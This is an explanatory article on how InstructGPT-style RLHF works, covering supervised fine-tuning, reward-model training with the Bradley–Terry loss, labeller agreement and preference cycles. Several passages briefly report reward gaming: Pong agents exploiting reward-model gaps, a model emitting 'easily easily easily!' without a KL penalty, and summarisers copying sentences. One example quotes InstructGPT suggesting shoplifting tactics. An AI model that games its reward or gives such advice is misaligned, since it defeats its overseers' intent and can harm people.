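# InstructGPT-style reinforcement learning from human feedback: how the reward-model and PPO pipeline works and how it fails

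## Background: from predicting text to learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its output. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a language model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and named the result InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. A second network learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers that this network scored higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats this pipeline as the standard form of RLHF but also covers newer methods that don't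 use a second network.

### What a pretrained model does

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_k)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p(s_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the probability it assigns to a vast collection of text, mostly from the internet. The model then generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from its distribution and adding it to the text so far. This procedure takes no account of what anyone requested or whether the output helped them. Given a prompt (the text a user supplies), the pretrained model continues it with the kind of text that tends to follow it on a web page.

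The likely continuation of a prompt is often not an answer to it. One prompt that Ouyang and colleagues print asks for a shopping list and then gives a recipe for stuffed zucchini, which stops after the cheese goes on top. The contractor answered with a list of ingredients. GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next line, which said to bake the dish uncovered at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes. This is a very good prediction of the next words, but it isn't a shopping list. Another prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 produced three more definitions, each followed by the same instruction, as though continuing a vocabulary worksheet. InstructGPT did only somewhat better on the recipe. It also wrote the baking line, then added a shopping list with quantities (eight zucchini, a pound of beef) that appear nowhere in the recipe. The researchers chose these prompts to show a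 range of tasks, but they did not select among the outputs.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, drew the same distinction between predicting the next word and safely doing what the user wants in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). GPT-3 already had some of this ability, though. Ouyang and colleagues found that putting a well-chosen set of worked examples before the instruction made its answers considerably better.

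One remedy is to keep training the model to predict text, but only on good examples that people write for the purpose. InstructGPT's training begins this way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons why this may not be enough. An objective that rewards matching human text doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate the poor examples in the collection along with the good ones.

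### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning trains on a score instead of a text to match. In a typical application, such as playing a game or controlling a robot, an agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links situations to actions, to increase the reward it collects on average.

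A language model fits this scheme with little alteration. The situation is the prompt $x$, the action is the whole response $y$, and the policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to each possible response. With $D$ standing for the collection of prompts and $r(x,y)$ for the reward, training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

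In practice this means drawing a prompt, letting the model respond, scoring the response, and making high-scoring responses more likely. Training this way requires a person or a program to supply the score $r$, but it doesn't require a correct answer for each prompt.

One more quantity recurs throughout work on RLHF. Training moves the policy away from where it started, and researchers need to know how far. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

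$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, that the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and that training has moved the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.529-0.161=0.368\text{ nats}$$

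Swapping the two distributions in the formula would give 0.511, so their order matters. An unchanged policy would score 0, and a policy that always answered A would score $\ln 2\approx0.693$. If the reference policy had produced A only once in a hundred draws, a policy that always answered A would score $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats. Real models spread their probability over an enormous number of responses, so much larger values are possible. For example, a policy that always gives the same response would score 10 nats if the reference policy produced that response about once in 22,000 draws.

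### Why people compare answers

Reward traditionally comes from a formula, which works when the task comes with a score, as many video games do. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The formula would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what its designer wanted. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, presents this as a safety problem, since getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour.

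Formulas for scoring text have a similar problem. ROUGE, the usual one for summaries, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with the choices of their labellers (the people paid to judge outputs) on pairs of summaries. When the pairs came from models trained by imitation, the labellers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When the pairs came from models trained on human feedback, which wrote better summaries, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

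People could instead demonstrate what they want, but some behaviour is hard to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues give the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. Text is easier to demonstrate, since anyone can write an answer. But as Liu and colleagues point out, choosing between two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch, and for qualities such as tone or creativity it is hard to name a single correct response.

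Labellers choose between answers because marks are harder to use consistently, even though a mark out of ten would in theory carry more information. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried marks from 1 to 10 in an early version of their project and gave them up. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently. Marks could bunch around 7 and 8, which let simple strategies pass the quality checks. Marks also drifted as the model changed and labellers adjusted their expectations. A comparison avoids most of these problems because one person judges both responses at the same time.

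The evidence that comparisons also make better training data is mixed. Christiano and colleagues simulated the labeller with a program that had access to the true reward. On simulated robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither had a consistent advantage.

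To turn comparisons into a reward, researchers train a network, called the reward model, to score responses. As with chess ratings, the gap between two scores predicts how often a labeller would prefer one response to the other. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons record only which response the labeller preferred, so when a labeller picks the less bad of two bad answers, the data doesn't show that both were bad.

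### From simulated robots to instructions

Researchers had been training agents on human preferences for years before 2017, mostly on small problems. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the approach work with large neural networks. Their system showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, the agent trained on the reward model's output, and the person compared clips of the agent's newest behaviour, all at the same time. The reward model saves labour because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. In this work, people judged less than 1% of the agent's practice.

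On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought agents close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, the human-trained agent did better than one trained by a comparable algorithm on the game's own score, because labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the human-trained agent never got past the first level. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour. This task had no true reward to check against. According to DeepMind (2017), half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases.

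In the same experiments, the researchers found a problem that is important for language models. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and agents exploited what it missed. Some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons of the agent's current behaviour during training largely prevented this.

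Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) then combined human demonstrations with comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents had recordings of human play from the start and received comparisons as they trained.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and labellers picked the best of four responses. Following earlier work on dialogue and music, the team subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The penalty was essential. In a trial without it, where the reward was a program's rating of how positive a text sounded, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!". The team adjusted the penalty to hold the divergence near 10 nats for cheerful continuations of a story and 6 nats for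 vividly descriptive ones. With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of cases for cheerful continuations and 86% for descriptive ones.

In summarisation, however, the model had mostly learned to copy after 60,000 labels, taking whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts, a result that is hard to believe, and they liked the first three sentences of the post even better. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. The researchers concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. They also blamed collecting labels continuously, because a careless worker's choices could enter training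 before anyone noticed.

Stiennon and colleagues worked on the same Reddit task with larger models and paid much more attention to the labellers. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Each policy started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries.

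This time the gains look real. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Length explains some of the improvement, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length. A harder objection is that the researchers were unable to test what labellers could have achieved by spending the same thousands of hours writing high-quality summaries for the model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons add a great deal to imitation of existing Reddit summaries, but not that they beat an equal effort spent on better examples.

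InstructGPT extended this recipe from one task to the range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted. In the first stage, labellers write example answers to prompts (demonstrations), and GPT-3 learns to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. In the second, labellers rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. In the third, a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, under a KL penalty. The second and third stages can be repeated with responses from the newest policy, although most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models trained only with the first stage. Ouyang and colleagues describe the procedure as aligning the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", chiefly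 the labellers they hired and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

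## Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

Customers didn't often send instructions to the original GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first prompts used to train it to follow instructions. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, chosen for variety. Some gave an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets marked positive or negative. The rest were based on uses people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which developers send prompts to its models. OpenAI trained a first model on labellers' answers to these prompts and released it as a beta in early 2021.

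From then on, most new prompts came from customers who tried that model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. A recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues left out data from customers' finished products, removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 from any one user. They also divided the data by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data. The result was three datasets, with these numbers of training prompts:

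| Dataset | Written by labellers | Written by customers | Total | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT dataset contains fewer distinct tasks than prompts. When a labeller wrote one instruction with several worked examples, the researchers made several prompts from it, each with a different set of those examples as context. The demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for labellers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Supervised fine-tuning therefore trained GPT-3 mostly on short answers to tasks that labellers had invented, whereas PPO used only customers' prompts.

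Those requests were mostly open-ended. Labellers sorted the customers' prompts in the reward-model dataset by use, and 45.6% were requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% brainstorming, 8.4% chat and 6.6% rewriting. Summarisation, classification, questions about a supplied text and extraction together made up about 12%. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

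This mix helps to explain why a small set of demonstrations could compete with much larger public collections. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the model trained on about 13,000 demonstrations. Public collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but those two types made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

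### Choosing and instructing the labellers

OpenAI hired its contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also answered a few sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. The thresholds were roughly 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking and a grade of 6 for the written answers, but the final choice was subjective.

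This screening favoured people whose judgments already matched the researchers'. The researchers then trained and supported them much as Stiennon and colleagues had done, with detailed instructions for each task. Labellers had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and skip the prompt if that was very unclear. They couldn't ask the writer or see where the answer would appear.

While labellers were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. A labeller could still prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice.

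Ouyang and colleagues say that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them raised design questions they left for later. A model would have to refuse some requests, but how much it should refuse depends on the application, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. One of their examples shows the effect of the training priority. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and befriending or bribing an employee, while GPT-3 only produced more questions, including how to get away with murder. The final evaluation thus used a standard that had not been used for the training labels, which probably made the test harder for InstructGPT on prompts of this kind.

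### Training on the demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining, next-token prediction, but applies it to the labellers' answers. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ of $T$ tokens, it adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers, not prompts.

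Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at $9.65\times10^{-6}$ for the models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters and at $5.03\times10^{-6}$ for the 175-billion-parameter model, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its starting value. Each update used 32 examples for the two smaller models and 8 for the largest. They applied dropout, which randomly disables part of the network during training to limit memorisation, at a rate of 0.2. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations per second).

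The researchers chose among the resulting models by the reward model's score on held-out prompts. The reward model was trained on human comparisons, so those comparisons influenced which model became the imitation baseline in their results.

### Why training continued after the loss got worse

OpenAI didn't choose the fine-tuned model by its loss on held-out demonstrations, the usual method, because that loss was misleading. It was lowest after one epoch and then rose, which normally means that a model is memorising its training data and training should stop. But with more epochs, the model's outputs got higher scores from the reward model and higher ratings from labellers.

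A likely explanation is that held-out loss depends on the probability a model gives to one labeller's exact words. For the "serendipity" prompt, the labeller wrote a sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom. A model could write an excellent sentence about something else and give this one almost no probability. Repeated training on the same demonstrations also makes a model more confident, which raises the loss wherever a held-out demonstration uses different wording. If the probability of the labeller's token drops from 0.2 to 0.02, its loss rises from 1.6 to 3.9 nats, even if the token the model now ranks as most likely is just as good.

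*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a similar effect in pretraining. A one-billion-parameter model was trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. Its held-out loss rose, but on multiple-choice questions the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong options kept widening. Another possible factor is exposure bias. In training, a model always continues a person's text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) suggests that this is why accuracy on long maths and programming solutions kept rising until the fifth or sixth epoch.

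Kopiczko and colleagues recently trained Olmo3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on long worked solutions, keeping the number of updates fixed and varying how often the examples repeated. One epoch, or pass, through 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17% on hard maths and science tests, while 32 epochs through 1,600 examples gave 39%, although held-out loss rose substantially. Some of this gain came from the models learning to end their answers. They finished 24% of their answers after one epoch and 89% after 32. Too much repetition reduced accuracy in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which peaked at 29% after eight epochs and fell to 12% after 128. The researchers leave the cause of the benefit as an open problem.

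Other datasets give the opposite result. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested four datasets from customers of the company Baseten. After about two epochs, held-out loss rose, judged quality did not improve and the models became worse at following general instructions. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of programming problems, the model from the epoch with the lowest held-out loss was also among the best at solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts. That measure rewards variety, which memorisation would tend to reduce. Sixteen epochs therefore suited OpenAI's demonstrations and raters but is not a general rule for fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues' decision to judge the answers directly is better supported.

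For PPO, the researchers trained a new model from GPT-3 rather than using this 16-epoch one. They trained it on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. This model was both the starting point for PPO and the reference policy for its KL penalty. They had tried one and two epochs, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text. The 10% mix looked best, but PPO's results did not seem very sensitive to the choice.

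Later work gives a reason to start reinforcement learning from a lightly fine-tuned model. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for between 1 and 32 epochs, and found that reinforcement learning added less to the models with the most fine-tuning. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a study of mathematical problems in wireless communication, reinforcement learning gave noticeably worse accuracy when it started from the last fine-tuning checkpoint than from an earlier one. If a model's attempts are nearly all alike, reinforcement learning has few better ones to reinforce. However, neither study used human comparisons, and the trials that Ouyang and colleagues describe stop at two epochs, so this evidence doesn't establish that PPO would have done worse starting from a model fine-tuned for 16 epochs.

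### What imitation can and cannot teach

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, imitation can teach anything people can demonstrate but nothing they can only judge, and a model trained this way can at best match its demonstrator. Imitation also copies mistakes, as Stiennon and colleagues warned. One OpenAI labeller, summarising a news report, wrote that unemployment claims had risen from 860,000 to 870,000, but the report gave the first figure as 866,000.

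But the ceiling is less firm than this suggests, because the model also has abilities from pretraining. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on another model's maths solutions. When they used only solutions that ended in a wrong answer, it solved 40.0% of the problems in a 2024 maths competition after 16 epochs, compared with 37.3% when they used correct solutions. Since the answers it trained on were wrong, it more likely learned how to set out a long solution and drew the mathematics from pretraining. The wrong solutions may also have come from harder and more instructive problems.

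Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument for this view in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model, also called LIMA, on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no comparisons or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers judged its answers equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases, and equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43%. The researchers proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people.

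LIMA shows that a few good demonstrations can teach a model a lot, but it doesn't show that human feedback is unnecessary. LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different pretrained models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The researchers also wrote most of the test prompts. LIMA was less reliable than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak answer. Trained on only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, it responded safely to 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

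People can also prefer answers from a model that is worse at the task. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's examples with one trained on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA-style model got many more maths problems wrong, but its answers won more head-to-head comparisons.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They looked for the shortest program that could bring a pretrained model to a given score, counting any prompt, training examples or new parameters as part of the program's length. On school maths, the pretrained models scored at most 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the largest model to 72.2%. One of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.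 So a tiny amount of information can be enough for a model to use much of its existing ability, but the last part of the improvement may need far more.

The other weakness Stiennon and colleagues raised, that the loss doesn't distinguish harmless differences from mistakes, shows up in open-ended requests. *How2Everything* (2026) tested this with practical procedures, where many answers can be right. Training on one reference answer per task changed the scores of three pretrained models by between −0.3 and +1.2 points. Three models that had already learned to follow instructions got worse, one of them by 8.2 points. The likely reason is that the score accepted any procedure without a critical failure, while fine-tuning pushed the models towards one particular version. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes the limit to what the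 demonstrations cover rather than to imitation itself. If they contain no example of a behaviour, the loss doesn't help the model discover it.

Training on scores or comparisons can still improve a model after imitation has stopped helping. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy on competition maths from 48.7% to 84.8%, partly because the model gave an answer more often. Its score for following English instructions rose from 73.3% to 87.2%, but its score on one set of instructions in Indian languages fell from 40.5% to about 33%. The evidence in *Olmo 3* (2025) is closer to InstructGPT's second stage because it concerns comparisons. Training a fine-tuned model to prefer a strong model's answers to a much weaker model's produced large gains in maths and programming after imitation had stopped helping.

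## The reward model: turning rankings into a score

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each response, but labellers' rankings give only an order. In InstructGPT's second stage, labellers saw four to nine responses to the same prompt. They rated each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for example, whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked the set from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings.

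### From comparisons to a loss

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength and assumes that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three times in four. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

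$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that labellers will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. In other words, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds.

Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If a labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the model gave that choice a probability of $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l))$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For a prompt with $K$ ranked responses, the loss averages over every pair:

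$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\ln\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose that a reward model scores four responses at 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D, and that a labeller ranks them A, C, B, D. This ranking gives six comparisons:

| Labeller's choice | Score gap | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
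| A over B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| C over B | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| C over D | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The mean loss is 0.35. A model that gave all four responses the same score would have a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Nearly half of the total comes from C and B, the only pair the model put in the wrong order.

Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the wrong outcome. That push is 0.62 for C over B but only 0.08 for A over D. Adding up all six comparisons gives +0.71 for C, +0.53 for A, −0.53 for D and −0.71 for B. A's score rises even though A is already on top, because the loss keeps shrinking as a correct gap widens. Disagreement between labellers stops the gap from growing forever. If 73% of them prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score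 is about 1 higher than B's.

### How OpenAI trained it

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer, which outputs a single number instead of predicting the next token. This layer computes the number from the network's internal representation of the text, which has 12,288 features in the largest GPT-3. Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey that fitting this layer alone would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. In practice, training adjusts the rest of the network as well.

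InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. Mostly for historical reasons, OpenAI started it from a GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on nine public language datasets. Starting from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised fine-tuned model gave similar results.

The comparisons in one ranking depend heavily on each other. Nine responses produce 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. If a labeller ranks A above C and C above B, it follows that A ranks above B. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a response could contribute to eight separate updates in a single pass through the data, and the reward model overfitted. They therefore put all the comparisons from a prompt into the same batch, so that they contributed to one update. This greatly improved accuracy and loss on held-out data. It also required less computation, since the network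 needed only nine forward passes to score the responses in all 36 comparisons.

Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but a second pass through the data quickly caused overfitting. Labellers' ratings of the supervised model, by contrast, had kept improving through 16 passes.

The interface encouraged labellers to tie responses of similar quality. The loss function is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which one response must win, so the researchers dropped the ties. This left the reward model without direct evidence that two responses are equally good. The researchers could instead have counted a tie as half a win for each response, which would make the loss lowest when the two scores are equal.

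The loss depends only on differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so a poem that scores 2 is not necessarily better than a summary that scores 1. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers shifted all the scores by a constant so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. This makes zero a rough reference point, but a single constant can't correct for differences between prompts.

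OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest policy was about 29 times the size of its reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have reached a lower loss, but its training was less stable. That made it a worse starting point for the network PPO uses to estimate future reward, which OpenAI initialized from the reward model. Two more networks of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies. Using one reward model for all three policies also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

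### What the agreement and accuracy figures limit

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Held-out labellers, who produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. This is a little surprising, since OpenAI had screened the training labellers partly for agreement with its researchers and had not screened the held-out group.

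To measure the reward model's accuracy, the researchers split their labellers into five groups, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of those of the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the reward model had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared, but the test doesn't show whether people outside OpenAI's pool share them.

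The reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which labellers agree with each other, so 72.4% isn't necessarily close to the maximum. This is because accuracy compares a noisy judgement with a prediction that needn't be noisy, while agreement compares two noisy judgements. Suppose that on every pair, each labeller independently picks the more popular response with a probability of 0.836. Two labellers will then agree $0.836^2+0.164^2\approx72.6\%$ of the time, but a model that always predicted the more popular response would be right 83.6% of the time.

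Now suppose that labellers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and effectively toss a coin on the rest. They will again agree about 72.6% of the time, but in this case no model can be more accurate than that, because the coin tosses are unpredictable. If labellers choose independently and the pairs are similar, the real ceiling lies between these two cases. InstructGPT's reward model may have been almost as accurate as possible, or it may have fallen 11 points short.

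Repeated judgements by the same person help to separate these possibilities. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small and the task is narrower than InstructGPT's, but the result suggests that much of the apparent error in reward models comes from labels that the same labeller would not reproduce. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum accuracy of reward models at 60–75% and call for research into the upper bounds for different kinds of preference data.

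Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters for training. Ranking two nearly identical answers in the wrong order lowers it as much as ranking a dangerous answer above a good one. It also doesn't distinguish random mistakes, which largely cancel out over the 256,000 responses that PPO generated for each InstructGPT model, from systematic ones, which push the policy in the same direction every time.

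### Does a single score fit people's choices?

The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption about preferences. If labellers choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time, because the gaps between scores add up. No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Preferences can form a cycle even when no labeller is confused. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes an annotator who prefers sentence A to B and B to C because of their grammar, but prefers C to A because C is more fluent. Majority votes can also form a cycle when each voter is consistent but the voters differ. InstructGPT's data would not show the first kind of cycle within a single labelling task, because a ranking can't record one.

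*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. If labellers choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, each step has log-odds of 0.405. The loop then adds up to 1.216, so no scores can reproduce these preferences. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

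The result is worse when some pairs appear in the dataset much more often than others. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If labellers in the example never compare A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that 69% of people will prefer A to C, when 60% prefer C. The choice of responses to compare can therefore affect the scores as much as the labellers' opinions do.

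Pukdee and colleagues also find that the model is certain to fit exactly when the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources, as they do if a developer always pairs a strong model's answer, as the winner, with a weak model's. The ideal score is then the logarithm of how much more likely the response is to come from the winning source than from the losing one. This score measures resemblance to the strong model's answers, which is not quite the same as quality.

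How much cycles matter depends on how common they are. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, under a standard model of random rankings with at least three labellers, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. This is correct if "fully" means perfectly, but a single cycle among thousands of responses would satisfy the theorem, and it would do little harm if the three responses were about equally good.

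The harm also depends on what causes the cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles in language models' own choices may appear when a model switches between several orderings, each of them consistent, and researchers pool its choices. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that cycles in preference data typically involve near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several defensible best answers, or groups of annotators who disagree. Its developers kept the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation and corrected or down-weighted labels that formed cycles.

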